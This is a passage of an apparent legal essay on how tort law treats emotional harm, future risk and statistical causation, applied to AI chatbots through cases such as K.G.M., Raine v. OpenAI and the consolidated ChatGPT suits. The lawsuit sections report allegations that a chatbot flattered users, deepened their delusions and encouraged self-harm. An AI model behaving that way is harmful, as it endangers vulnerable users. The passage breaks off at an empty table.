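The same court narrowed recovery in *Thing v. La Chusa* (1989). Maria Thing lost because she had neither seen nor heard the car strike her son. Her daughter told her about it, and she ran out to find him bloody and unconscious in the road, and believed he was dead. The court turned the *Dillon* guidelines into fixed requirements. A claimant had to be closely related to the victim, be present when the injury happened and aware that it was happening, and suffer serious distress beyond what an unconnected witness would feel. The majority imposed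 these limits because it thought foreseeability could not set one, since "there are clear judicial days on which a court can foresee forever", and not because it claimed that a mother who arrives a minute late suffers less.

A 2012 volume of the third Restatement keeps most of these compromises. A person can recover for serious emotional harm caused by carelessness if it put her in immediate danger of bodily harm, or if she perceived a close family member's injury as it happened. Section 47 adds a more flexible category for activities and relationships in which carelessness is especially likely to cause serious emotional harm. The traditional examples are undertakers who mishandle a body and telegraph companies that wrongly announce a death. Neither contact nor physical symptoms are necessary.

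Grey would go further and let juries judge whether emotional injuries are genuine, as they do with physical ones, once a judge has checked that the expert evidence is reliable. Grey argues this mainly because neuroscience increasingly reveals brain changes that accompany conditions such as post-traumatic stress disorder. This answers the fear of faking well, and Daniel Ware's case makes it hard to defend a blanket rule based on that fear. But a brain scan would not have helped Maria Thing, whose distress the court never doubted. Grey concedes that judges would still need other tools, such as ordinary duty and proximate cause analysis, to keep liability from becoming unlimited.

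### England's recognised illness and its limits for witnesses

English law guards against faked and trivial claims by requiring negligence claimants with no physical injury to have a diagnosis of a recognised psychiatric illness, such as clinical depression or post-traumatic stress disorder. Grief, fear and ordinary unhappiness are not enough, however intense. The test would have helped Daniel Ware, but it would exclude many Americans who recover for serious distress without a diagnosis.

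A person who witnesses harm to someone else needs more than a psychiatric diagnosis to recover damages. *Alcock v Chief Constable of South Yorkshire Police* arose from the 1989 Hillsborough disaster, in which police let too many people into part of a football stadium and 97 people eventually died. Relatives sued over psychiatric illness, and in 1991 the House of Lords rejected every claim before it. A witness needed a close tie of love and affection with the victim, had to be close to the event or its immediate aftermath, and had to perceive it with their own senses. Claims by parents who had watched on television failed. A man who was at the ground when two of his brothers died also lost, because the court would presume a close tie for parents and spouses but required brothers to prove one.

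The UK Supreme Court narrowed the category again in *Paul v Royal Wolverhampton NHS Trust* (2024). Two girls, aged nine and twelve, saw their father collapse in the street with a fatal heart attack. They alleged that a hospital had carelessly missed his heart disease 14 months earlier. By six to one, the court held that a witness can recover only if they saw an accident, meaning an unexpected and unintended event that injures someone, or risks doing so, by violent external means. Watching a relative die of an illness that a doctor failed to treat does not count. The majority also dropped an older requirement that the witness's illness come from a sudden shock, which made claims slightly easier for people who witness accidents, though the ruling excludes nearly everyone else.

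### Three claimants

In one hypothetical case, a mother looks out of her window, sees a delivery robot run over her son's legs, and develops post-traumatic stress disorder. In a second, a company shuts down a companion chatbot with a week's notice, and a man who has talked to it every night for two years grieves for months but never sees a doctor. In a third, a woman uses a general-purpose chatbot for hours a day, withdraws from her friends, and is diagnosed with major depression.

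| Rule | Mother at the window | Companion's user | User with depression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Zone of danger | Fails | Fails | Fails, unless she was in immediate physical danger |
| Bystander rule (*Thing*, Restatement) | Succeeds | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Intentional infliction | Fails | Fails, unless the company behaved outrageously | Fails, unless the company behaved outrageously |
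| Restatement's special relationships | Does not apply | Arguable | Arguable |
| English law | Succeeds | Fails for want of an illness | Has an illness, but must still establish a duty |

The mother has a good claim because her case is an ordinary road accident, except that software was driving. If her son instead harmed himself in his bedroom after weeks of conversation with a chatbot, and she found him an hour later, her claim would fail under *Thing* because she was not present. An English court would probably say that she had not witnessed an accident. The witness rules suit sudden events in public places, but much of the psychological harm that people attribute to chatbots develops slowly and in private.

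*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) treats "vulnerability to product sunsetting" as a hazard in its own right and presents its effects as hypotheses for researchers to test. In America, the best argument for a user whose companion is discontinued is that a company selling companionship, like an undertaker dealing with a bereaved family, has entered a relationship in which carelessness is especially likely to cause serious distress. The company would answer that it sold a subscription and was entitled to stop. In England, the user would generally need a recognised psychiatric illness. Prolonged grief disorder would be hard to establish because the American psychiatric manual, the DSM, requires the death of a person for that diagnosis, but the user might qualify for another, such as depression.

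The woman with depression has the most promising of the new claims. She used the product herself, so the limits on claims by witnesses do not apply to her, and doctors already recognise her illness. But the law has not settled whether the maker of a conversational product owes its users reasonable care for their mental health. A Los Angeles jury considered a similar claim against social media companies in 2026.

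### The K.G.M. trial

The claimant, called K.G.M. by the court and Kaley by her lawyers, was 20 at trial. Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) reported her account that she started using YouTube at six and Instagram at eleven, withdrew from her friends and family, and ran to the bathroom at school to check how many likes her posts had received. She blamed the platforms for depression, anxiety and body dysmorphia, a disorder marked by preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance. TikTok and Snap, the company behind Snapchat, settled before the trial, leaving Meta and Google's YouTube as defendants.

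Her lawyers focused on the apps' design because Section 230, a 1996 federal law, protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. They blamed infinite scrolling, autoplay, constant notifications and beauty filters, and compared the apps to a "digital casino". Jurors saw an internal Meta memo showing that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to competing apps, although Instagram's minimum age was 13. According to Mealey's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In 'Addiction' Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026), she also alleged that the companies had breached their duty by failing to warn of the risks of using the platforms.

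The companies argued that scientists had not shown that social media causes mental illness. They pointed to medical records describing emotional and physical abuse at the plaintiff's home, and noted that her own therapist had never recorded social media as a factor. Much of their defence therefore depended on how the judge defined causation for the jury. Jurors had to find only that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in causing her harm, not that the platforms had created her difficulties. California's standard instruction defines a substantial factor as one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It must be more than remote or trivial but need not be the only cause, so a juror could believe everything the defence said about her home and still find for her.

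On 25 March 2026 the jury found Meta and YouTube liable by votes of 10–2, where a civil verdict in California requires nine votes. It awarded $3 million in compensation, with Meta responsible for 70% and YouTube for 30%. It awarded another $3 million to punish the companies (punitive damages), with $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube. The day before, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million under that state's consumer protection laws.

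The rules on emotional harm did not bar Kaley's claim, even though she had no physical injury. Her case would have been much harder to pursue in Kansas. California has been comparatively generous to direct victims of negligence, as opposed to witnesses. In *Molien v. Kaiser Foundation Hospitals* (1980), its Supreme Court let a man sue for serious distress without physical injury after a doctor wrongly told his wife that she had syphilis. Such a claimant must still show that the defendant owed them a duty of care. In 2023, Judge Carolyn Kuhl, who oversees the California social media cases, allowed negligence claims to go ahead but dismissed the claims for strict product liability.

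Judge Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict on 9 June (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). YouTube filed its notice of appeal on 13 July, less than a week after Meta (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026). A jury's verdict binds only the parties, so the appeal matters more for other claimants than the award does. The companies' lawyers repeatedly raised Section 230 at trial, and an appeal court could reverse on that ground without ruling on psychiatric harm.

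No second jury has reached a verdict in the California proceeding. *K.G.M.* was a bellwether, a test case meant to help both sides value the more than 3,000 other cases pending. The next trial was due in July, but TikTok, YouTube and Snap settled and the claimant then dropped her case against Meta. The cases of two teenagers, Kadence from Mississippi and Shawna from Illinois, were due to be tried together in the autumn. TikTok and YouTube settled weeks before the trial. Meta settled during jury selection, according to Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*, and Snap settled on 2 November, the week opening statements were due.

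The settlement terms are confidential. Bansal (2026), in *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?*, quotes Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, who thinks the companies have decent defences, especially on causation, but are settling even cases they might win because they fear a massive verdict. If he is right, the settlements are evidence about juries but not much evidence about the strength of the law. They also don't resolve the concern that there could be too many claimants. If 3,000 people each received Kaley's $3 million in compensation, the total would be $9 billion, and a separate federal proceeding has more than 3,000 other cases. Courts have been stricter with claimants one step removed from the children. Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits* reported that a California appeal court refused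 to revive negligence and nuisance claims by four school districts.

### Raine v. OpenAI and the chatbot suits

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam, after his long conversations with ChatGPT. They claimed strict product liability, negligence, unfair business practices and wrongful death, alleging that ChatGPT's design was defective and that OpenAI had failed to warn of its dangers. OpenAI responded in November that Adam's own misuse of the platform caused his suicide (Kang, 2025, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*).

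Seven more suits followed on 6 November 2025. Their lawyers asked the court to handle all eight together, which OpenAI supported and the Raines opposed. Judge Stephen Murphy of San Francisco Superior Court granted the request on 3 February 2026 and added four newer cases (*Order Re*, 2026). According to the lawyers' motion, all eight suits concern the model GPT-4o and harm in or after April 2025. The complaints blame a memory that stored intimate details, human-like mannerisms, a tendency to flatter and agree, persistent prompts to keep talking, and round-the-clock availability that could displace human relationships. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), which published the motion, cautions that it is a partisan document.

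The litigation is still at an early stage. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reported in August that Judge Ethan Schulman had appointed four co-lead lawyers and a six-member steering committee for the claimants. More suits have been filed since then, and their lawyers expect them to join the proceeding. A related federal case is continuing separately. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, and his estate blames ChatGPT for his suicide. The Daily Journal (2026) reported that a judge declined in April to pause the estate's claim while the state courts dealt with Adams's death.

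| Basis of the claim | Suits |
|---|---|
| Death of the user | *Raine*, *Shamblin*, *Lacey*, *Enneking*, *Fox* (over the death of Joseph Ceccanti), *Habib*, and the Soelberg estate's federal suit |
| Death of someone else | *First County Bank* (over the killing of Suzanne Adams) |
| Delusions or psychosis in a living user | *Madden*, *Irwin*, *Brooks*, *Hill*, *Works* |
| Psychological harm described in other terms | *Hebert* |
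| Harm to users generally, including to critical thinking | Suits by eight state attorneys general |

The death cases do not require courts to recognise a new kind of compensable harm, because legislatures long ago gave families a claim for wrongful death, whether or not the parents witnessed anything. In California, the claim covers the loss of a child's love and companionship but not the parents' grief. The serious dispute is over causation. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act, which breaks the causal link between a defendant's carelessness and the death. They make exceptions where the defendant had the person in its care or brought on an impulse the person could not control. Four of the suits try to avoid this rule by alleging that OpenAI broke California's law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. Defendants can also argue that a chatbot's words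 are protected speech, but a federal judge declined to accept that defence at an early stage in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*.

Hannah Madden, Jacob Irwin and Allan Brooks are alive, and their suits are closer to the case of the woman with depression. All three allege "AI-related delusional disorder", and Madden and Irwin also allege suicidal thoughts. Delusional disorder is an established diagnosis, which broadly requires delusions lasting at least a month without the other main symptoms of schizophrenia. "AI-related" describes an alleged cause and is not a DSM term. An English court would want a psychiatrist to confirm the illness before it considered the cause. The same applies to Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, who sued in October 2026 and, according to their lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026), suffered "AI-induced psychosis" and are recovering.

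Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a suit by a man with bipolar disorder who says that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged a suicide attempt. Being ill before using the chatbot does not defeat such a claim, because a defendant can be liable for making a condition worse, but the claimant has to show what harm the chatbot added.

Claimants like these can answer the *Mitchell* court's worry about feigned injury better than most, because a chat log is a dated record of what the system wrote and how the user replied. No such record existed of the fright in the Rochester street. But the log cannot show whether the user would have become ill anyway. Nor does it reduce the number of possible claimants. According to the lawyers' own motion, ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users in August 2025.

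The harm Paul Hebert alleges is further from a recognised illness. He filed suit himself in May 2026 after the claimants' law firms he approached did not take his case. Tech Observer's *OpenAI Faces Product Liability Lawsuit Over Alleged ChatGPT Harm* (2026) reported that he alleges an "iatrogenic spiral", meaning harm that the product caused or worsened, which he distinguishes from the psychosis cases. During one crisis, he says, ChatGPT told him to lock down his home while he had a firearm. One of his claims, intentional infliction of emotional distress, does not require a diagnosis but does require outrageous conduct, which in California must generally be aimed at the claimant or occur in his presence. Releasing a flawed model to the public would probably not meet that test. His allegation that OpenAI ignored four written notices that he was suicidal comes closer, because they concerned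 him personally.

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes complaints that eight state attorneys general filed on 14 October. Most of the examples involve violence, suicide, delusions or dangerous medical advice, but the complaints also mention a newer kind of harm, to critical thinking. The main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety, so the states may never have to prove that any particular user reasons less well than before. The rules on emotional harm would be little help to an individual who sued over that loss alone, because a person can become worse at reasoning without being ill, frightened or even unhappy.

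## Exposure, future risk and lost chances

Carelessness can also leave people healthy but in danger. Suppose faulty dosing software on a hospital's CT scanner gives 1,000 patients far more radiation than their doctors intended. None of them feels any different. Experts expect about 20 of them to develop a fatal cancer as a result, but cannot say which ones.

A patient might sue for the added risk itself, her fear of cancer, or the cost of regular tests to catch a tumour early. If she develops one and a doctor carelessly overlooks it, she might also sue him for her lost chance of recovery. Courts treat these as separate claims, so she can win one and lose another.

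### Increased risk and fear of illness

If damages for a fatal cancer are $1 million, the simplest way to compensate for a 2% risk is to pay each of the 1,000 patients $20,000. The hospital would pay $20 million in total, the amount it should owe for 20 deaths. But the 20 patients who fall ill would receive only 2% of their damages, and the other 980 would be paid for a disease they never get. Someone who thinks tort law exists to prevent harm may find that acceptable, particularly because patients who wait until they are ill may be unable to prove that the scanner caused their cancer, but it is harder to defend as compensation.

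Most American courts have refused to award damages for risk in this way. The best-known refusal is the New Jersey Supreme Court's decision in *Ayers v. Township of Jackson* (1987). A town had run its landfill so badly that chemicals leaked into the wells of 339 residents, some of whom drank the water for up to six years. Four of the chemicals were known to cause cancer. The residents' toxicologist said their risk had increased but could not say by how much, because nobody knew how the chemicals acted together.

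The court accepted that a greater risk of disease was an "injury" under the state's law on suing public bodies. But it refused to award damages for a risk that nobody could quantify, because courts would face vast numbers of claims over illnesses that might never occur, and juries would have no guide to what each was worth. It made clear that residents who later fell ill could sue again. Courts that allow claims for increased risk usually require proof that the illness is more likely than not to occur. Under that rule, a claimant with a 60% chance of cancer can recover for the cancer, but none of the CT patients can recover anything.

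Claims for fear of future illness also tend to fail when the claimant has no symptoms. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Metro-North Commuter Railroad Co. v. Buckley* (1997), Michael Buckley, a pipefitter, had spent about an hour of each working day for three years removing asbestos insulation, and was often covered in dust. His experts put his added risk of dying from cancer or another asbestos disease at between 1% and 5%. The railroad admitted negligence. Buckley sued under the federal statute that covers injured railway workers, which allows recovery for distress if the employer's carelessness caused a "physical impact". The Court held that contact with a substance that might cause disease years later was not such an impact.

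The justices doubted that a jury could tell a reasonable, genuine reaction to a modest rise in risk from an exaggerated one. Buckley had kept smoking and stayed in the job when he could have transferred. The Court also worried about the number of possible claims, since an estimated 21 million Americans had been exposed to asbestos at work. State courts in Texas and Georgia later relied on the decision when rejecting fear claims under their own law, according to a U.S. Department of Justice brief.

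California is slightly more open. Its Supreme Court held in *Potter v. Firestone* (1993) that a person can recover for fear of cancer in an ordinary negligence case if she is more likely than not to develop it. A claimant who is already ill from the exposure can often also recover for fear. In 2003, for example, the U.S. Supreme Court allowed railway workers with asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, to recover for a genuine and serious fear of cancer. As with other emotional harm, an accompanying physical injury makes recovery much easier.

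### The cost of medical monitoring

Medical monitoring means regular testing to catch a disease early. The residents in *Ayers* lost their claim for increased risk but won $8,204,500 for annual check-ups, about $24,000 each. The Supreme Court of New Jersey saw the two claims as protecting different interests. Compensating the residents for increased risk would have required the court to put a price on a danger, whereas the monitoring claim was for the cost of tests they would not have needed if the town had run its landfill properly. A doctor could list those tests and their prices.

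Buckley asked for the same thing, $950 a year for 36 years, or $34,200, and lost by seven votes to two. The U.S. Supreme Court compared this with the average settlement of about $12,500 that a group of asbestos manufacturers had been paying to people with asbestos injuries. It feared that payments to tens of millions of healthy people would use up money that the sick would need. It also thought it would be hard to tell which tests were extra. One of Buckley's own experts had conceded that the American Cancer Society recommended regular colon screening anyway. And where an employer or insurer already pays for testing, a cash award might not fund any additional tests.

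The two decisions differ less than their results suggest. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled only on a lump sum that the claimant could spend as he liked, and it left open whether a narrower remedy might be acceptable. In *Ayers*, the New Jersey court had itself recommended that later cases use a court-supervised fund that pays for tests as people take them. Such a fund would prevent windfalls and reduce the cost, because many people never turn up for testing. It would not limit the number of people who could join.

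*Buckley* interpreted a federal statute for railway workers, so state courts were free to ignore it. Most state high courts that have since faced the question have followed it, according to *The Restatement (Third) of Torts Proposes Abandoning Tort Law's Present Injury Requirement* (Schwartz and Appel, 2024). Schwartz and Appel are defence lawyers who oppose awarding monitoring costs to people without symptoms, but the decisions they list are easy to check. Courts in Illinois, New Hampshire and Delaware have all refused such awards since 2020, the Illinois court on the ground that "an increased risk of harm is not an injury."

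Sources differ on how many states allow medical monitoring claims without present injury. Schwartz and Appel report that a 2024 draft of the Restatement listed 16 states and the District of Columbia as allowing them, or appearing to, and 19 as rejecting them. Three of the 16 require some change in the body, such as damage to cells. Surveys by defence lawyers found 14 jurisdictions in favour and 28 against. Elsewhere the law is unclear or there are no cases. Judges created the right in most places where it exists, but Vermont's legislature enacted it by statute, as Jenner & Block's *Vermont Joins Growing Number of States Allowing Medical Monitoring* explains.

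Two recent decisions left the balance much as it was. In October 2025, Colorado's Court of Appeals rejected a claim by people living near a factory that released chemicals. According to a summary by the law firm Dechert (2025), the court held that merely absorbing a chemical is not bodily harm unless it changes "the body's structure or function". In August 2026, the Supreme Court of Georgia decided *Bio-Lab, Inc. et al. v. Fannie Tartt et al* (2026), a case about a chemical plant fire that forced more than 17,000 people to evacuate. A federal judge had asked whether people without present physical injury could obtain a monitoring programme. The Georgia court answered that they must first identify an injury the law recognises, and left the judge to decide whether they had. Its examples of recognised injuries included invasion of property rights as well as physical injury, so neighbours whose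 land the smoke crossed may have an argument that Colorado's claimants lacked.

### The Restatement's monitoring rule

The American Law Institute has responded to this disagreement with a rule in favour of monitoring. Under the version its members debated in 2023, a defendant pays for monitoring if its wrongful conduct exposed someone to a significantly increased risk of serious future bodily harm and so caused the need for tests. The tests must make earlier detection and treatment both possible and beneficial. They must also differ from what doctors would recommend without the exposure, and be reasonably necessary by accepted medical standards.

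Under the draft's commentary, a rise in cancer risk from 0.8% to 2% is enough to send a case to a jury, but a doubling or tripling of a minuscule risk is not. An increased risk of baldness does not qualify because baldness is not serious. Money for monitoring goes into a court-administered fund except in unusual cases. The CT patients would probably satisfy this rule if doctors had a useful test to offer them. They would have more trouble in Pennsylvania or West Virginia, where courts allow monitoring claims but require exposure to a proven hazardous substance and might not count excess radiation from a medical device. The Restatement has no such requirement, so a faulty program could be grounds for a claim as readily as a leaking landfill.

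In 2023, opponents moved to add a requirement of present physical injury, but the motion failed, according to the American Law Institute. Members approved a revised draft in 2024, subject to amendments made at the meeting, and then the whole volume in May 2025. The approved drafts represent the Institute's official position until it publishes the final text, according to its announcement, *Torts* (2025).

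Schwartz and Appel object that the rule does not match any state's law. They rely on surveys of case law by two members of the Institute, John Beisner and James Beck, and on that evidence the objection seems right. It is a good reason for judges not to treat the rule as a description of existing law, but it has less bearing on whether the rule is wise. The opponents' better argument, from *Buckley*, is that money spent on testing the healthy may not be available for the sick. Supporters answer that early detection saves some of that money later, which will be true of only some diseases. The draft's commentary suggests that courts might excuse a defendant whose liability would otherwise be virtually unlimited, but no court has adopted that limit.

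A statute can also determine whether healthy people can recover the cost of monitoring. In 2008, New Jersey's Supreme Court refused monitoring to people who had taken the painkiller Vioxx, because the state's product liability act defined "harm" in a way that did not cover it. So even in the state that decided *Ayers*, a healthy person cannot claim the cost of testing from the maker of a defective product. The AI LEAD Act would raise the same question, although its clause on financial injury would give claimants a stronger argument than they had in New Jersey.

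### Bodily change without symptoms

Exposure sometimes changes the body in a way the person cannot feel. English courts have twice decided whether such a change is damage, and they reached opposite answers.

The first case, *Rothwell v Chemical & Insulating Co* (2007), concerned pleural plaques, small areas of thickened tissue on the membrane around the lungs. They show that someone has breathed in asbestos. They almost never cause symptoms and do not turn into cancer, but people who have them face a higher risk of cancer from the same asbestos. English courts had awarded damages for plaques for about twenty years when the employers' insurers challenged the practice.

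The House of Lords sided with the insurers. Lord Hoffmann explained that damage means being appreciably worse off, and the plaques had not made the men worse off. Neither the risk of cancer nor anxiety about it was damage either. The men's lawyers argued that the plaques, the risk and the anxiety together amounted to an injury, but the judges replied that things that are not damage separately do not become damage when combined. One of the men, Mr Grieves, had developed clinical depression after learning of his plaques. This was a recognised psychiatric illness, as English law requires, but he lost because his employer could not have foreseen that the news would make a person of ordinary resilience ill.

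The Scottish Parliament disagreed, and its Damages (Asbestos-related Conditions) (Scotland) Act 2009 declares that pleural plaques caused by asbestos are a personal injury that is "not negligible". The Act covers past as well as future cases. Insurers challenged it and lost in the UK Supreme Court in 2011, and Northern Ireland passed a similar law that year. In England and Wales, workers still cannot recover damages for plaques, though the government paid £5,000 each to people who had already started claims. The Scottish legislators had no new medical evidence that plaques did any harm. They thought the workers deserved compensation, and a legislature can act on that view without fitting it to the existing definition of damage.

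In *Dryden v Johnson Matthey* (2018), a maker of catalytic converters failed to clean its factories properly and so exposed workers to platinum salts. Their immune systems produced antibodies to the salts. They had no symptoms, but further exposure would probably have given them running eyes, skin irritation or asthma. The company moved some of them to other work and dismissed others, and they lost earnings. The lower courts thought they had suffered only pure economic loss, like the café owner who lost trade when the police closed the junction.

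The UK Supreme Court unanimously held that the workers had suffered a personal injury. Lady Black reasoned that the change in their bodies had taken away their capacity to work around platinum salts, which was an ordinary part of their working lives, and that their lost wages followed from it. Pleural plaques, by contrast, do not reduce what a man can do, and he would be no worse off because of them even if he breathed in more asbestos. The test is whether the change reduces what the person's body can do in the life he actually leads, even if he cannot feel the change.

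The CT patients would not meet this test even if the radiation had damaged the DNA in some of their cells, because they could still do everything they did before. The test is also stricter than the rule in the American states that accept cell damage as enough for a medical monitoring claim.

### The lost chance of a better outcome

Lost-chance claims usually arise when a doctor's mistake makes an already ill patient less likely to recover. Ordinary causation rules are harsh on such patients. Suppose a cancer patient has a 45% chance of survival, her doctor carelessly misses the tumour, her chance falls to 15%, and she dies. She would probably have died even with good care, so her family cannot show that the mistake more likely than not caused her death, and they receive no damages. If her chance had fallen from 55% to 15%, they might receive full damages.

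Massachusetts abandoned this rule for medical cases in *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008). Its highest court treated the lost chance as the injury in its own right, so that the family has to prove only that the doctor more likely than not reduced the chance. The formula is:

damages = full damages × (chance before the mistake − chance after it)

The court's example used the figures above and assumed full damages of $600,000 for the death. The drop from 45% to 15% is 30 percentage points, so the family receives 30% of $600,000, or $180,000.

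Kimiyoshi Matsuyama had complained of stomach trouble for years before he died of stomach cancer in 1999. The jury found that his doctor had been negligent when Matsuyama still had a 37.5% chance of survival. It valued his death at $875,000 and awarded 37.5% of that, or $328,125, for the lost chance. This calculation treats his chance after the negligence as zero. A practical reason for the court's new rule was that, under the old one, a doctor could not be held liable for the death of a patient whose chances were already below half, however careless the doctor had been.

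The court limited its decision to medical malpractice, where good survival statistics often exist and where the doctor has undertaken to improve the patient's chances. A patient whose tumour was missed by a hospital's diagnostic AI could use the rule against a doctor who carelessly trusted the system. She would need a court to extend the rule before she could use it against the software's maker. The court also left open whether a patient can recover damages while she is still alive and the feared outcome has not happened.

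In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor had wrongly told Malcolm Gregg that a lump under his arm was harmless. It was a lymphoma, and the mistake delayed his treatment by nine months. The trial judge found that the delay had cut his chance of a cure, defined as ten years without the disease, from 42% to 25%. Under the Massachusetts formula he would have received 17% of full damages. The House of Lords, by three votes to two, awarded him nothing for the lost chance.

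Lord Hoffmann argued that a disease follows causes already at work in the patient, even when doctors can only give percentages. Gregg's cancer either would have responded to earlier treatment or would not, and the law deals with uncertainty about such facts by asking which answer is more likely. Lady Hale was more concerned about the effect on other cases, because almost any claim for an injury can be restated as a claim for the lost chance of avoiding it. If courts paid in proportion to chance, a claimant who can show a 70% probability that the defendant caused her injury would receive 70% of her damages instead of all of them. Letting claimants choose whichever measure suited them would be unfair to defendants. Lord Phillips saw a difficulty with Gregg's own figures because Gregg was still alive some nine years after the misdiagnosis and so was probably no longer an average patient.

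Lord Nicholls, dissenting, could see no sense in a law that compensates a patient who loses a 55% prospect of recovery but treats one who loses a 45% prospect as having lost nothing. Lady Hale's argument does not really answer him, because it concerns the drawbacks of changing the rule. But those drawbacks are real, and they explain why even courts that accept claims for lost chances have mostly limited them to medical cases. English law does compensate lost chances when the loss is financial. In *Chaplin v Hicks* (1911), an actress recovered £100 because a theatre manager's breach of contract deprived her of the chance to compete for one of twelve engagements among fifty finalists.

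### TransUnion v. Ramirez and the risk from bad data

Data can also put people at risk, but to sue over that risk in American federal court they need standing, which requires a concrete injury of their own. The leading case is *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). In 2011 a car dealer refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez because a TransUnion credit report listed his name as a potential match with a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. TransUnion had compared only first and last names. Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people whose files had the same kind of alert, under a statute that requires credit agencies to use reasonable procedures to keep reports accurate.

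The U.S. Supreme Court divided the class by whether TransUnion had sent a person's report to a business during the period the case covered. The 1,853 people whose reports had been sent had standing, because the harm closely resembled defamation. The other 6,332 did not have standing to seek damages for the inaccurate alerts, because no business had seen those alerts. Justice Brett Kavanaugh compared their position to that of someone whose enemy writes a defamatory letter and leaves it in a drawer.

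The 6,332 class members whose reports TransUnion had not sent out argued that they had at least faced the risk that it would. The Court replied that damages compensate for something that has happened, and for them it never did. A woman who drives home ahead of a reckless driver and arrives safely, it said, was in danger but ordinarily has no claim for damages. A person can seek an injunction against a risk that is "sufficiently imminent and substantial", because an injunction can stop a harm before it occurs. The Court left one way to claim damages for a risk, which is to show that the risk itself caused a separate harm, such as distress. The 6,332 had offered no evidence that they even knew about the alerts in their files. Because each had their own file, they did not face the further bar on grievances that everyone shares.

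The vote was five to four. Justice Clarence Thomas argued in dissent that courts had long let people sue over a violation of a private right without proof of further damage, and that Congress had given each consumer such a right. A legislature that wanted to make AI developers pay for exposing users to a new risk would probably do the same, by creating a right and a fixed payment for breaching it. After *TransUnion*, users not yet harmed by the risk would struggle to enforce that right in federal court.

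Victims of data theft have since tried to show that they have already been harmed. In *Clemens v. ExecuPharm* (2022), a federal appeals court let a former employee sue after a ransomware gang posted her data on the dark web. The risk of identity theft was imminent, and she had already suffered distress and spent time and money because of it.

State courts apply their own rules, and Georgia's have been fairly generous. In *Collins v. Athens Orthopedic Clinic* (2019), the court allowed patients whose records a hacker had stolen to proceed on allegations that identity theft was "imminent and substantial". The claimants in the chemical fire case relied on that decision. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Amici Curiae Brief of Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026) argues in response that illness from an exposure is only a possibility at some later date. The Chamber represents businesses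 that would have to pay, but the two situations do differ, because a thief who steals medical records usually means to use or sell them, while most people who breathe in a chemical never become ill from it.

### What it takes to recover for risk alone

In England and most American states, a healthy person cannot recover damages for risk alone unless she can show that she is more likely than not to become ill, and some courts also require a present symptom. In states that allow medical monitoring, she can recover the cost of tests, but not damages for the risk itself, if the defendant's wrong significantly raised her risk of serious disease and a doctor would prescribe tests she did not need before. A patient who has lost a chance of recovery needs figures for her prospects before and after the mistake, and usually has to wait until the outcome she feared has happened.

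These rules suit the CT patients much better than most people who worry about AI. If heavy use of a chatbot makes someone more likely to develop a delusional illness, she probably falls outside the Restatement's monitoring rule, which covers bodily harm, and doctors have no established test to offer her. She can get an injunction only if the harm is imminent. Proposals to charge AI developers for the risk of a catastrophe would need a legislature, or a very bold court, to drop the requirement that something has already happened to the person who sues.

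## Proving the cause when a harm shows only in statistics

Suppose no one sues over the 1,000 CT patients from the previous section until they fall ill. About one American in five dies of cancer, so roughly 200 of the patients would have died of it anyway, and the faulty dosing software raises the total to about 220. Doctors usually cannot tell tumours caused by radiation from other tumours. All 220 families have suffered a harm the law recognises, but each can show only a 9% chance (20 in 220) that the software caused the death, and a civil claimant needs more than 50%.

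### General and specific causation

General causation is whether something can cause a kind of harm, and specific causation is whether it caused a particular claimant's harm. The *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, a handbook for US federal judges, explains that epidemiology, the study of disease across populations, concentrates on general causation. Good studies can therefore establish that a product makes people ill without proving that it caused any particular claimant's illness.

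The usual measure is relative risk (RR), the rate of illness among people exposed to something divided by the rate among similar people who were not. If the studies are sound, the share of exposed people's cases that would not have occurred without the exposure is:

attributable fraction among the exposed = (RR − 1) / RR

Suppose a chatbot has a million heavy users, 20,000 of whom would have developed serious depression without it. If heavy use carries a relative risk of 1.35, then 27,000 develop serious depression, and the chatbot caused 7,000 of those cases, or about 26% (0.35 / 1.35). Each of the 27,000 has only a 26% chance of being ill because of the chatbot, so none of them can win on the statistics alone.

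A second formula covers a whole population, where p is the share of people exposed:

population attributable fraction = p(RR − 1) / (1 + p(RR − 1))

If heavy users make up 10% of a country's population, the chatbot accounts for about 3.4% of the country's depression cases. That figure is useful to a health ministry but of little help to a claimant, because it includes people who never used the product. Both formulas also assume that the association is causal, which is a serious assumption for chatbots because lonely and unhappy people may use them more in the first place.

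### The doubling-of-risk rule

At a relative risk of 2, half of the cases among exposed people are caused by the exposure. Above 2, any one of those cases is more likely than not to have been caused by it, so many courts accept a more than doubled risk as evidence of specific causation. In *Merrell Dow v. Havner* (1997), for example, the Supreme Court of Texas ruled against a family who blamed the morning-sickness drug Bendectin for a child's limb defect. The court thought the rule struck a fair balance between the needs of the law and the limits of science, but it declined to make a relative risk of 2 a "litmus test".

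The table applies the rule to the imaginary chatbot, assuming damages of $100,000 per person and no other evidence.

| Relative risk | People ill | Cases the chatbot caused | Cost of those cases | Damages the company owes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
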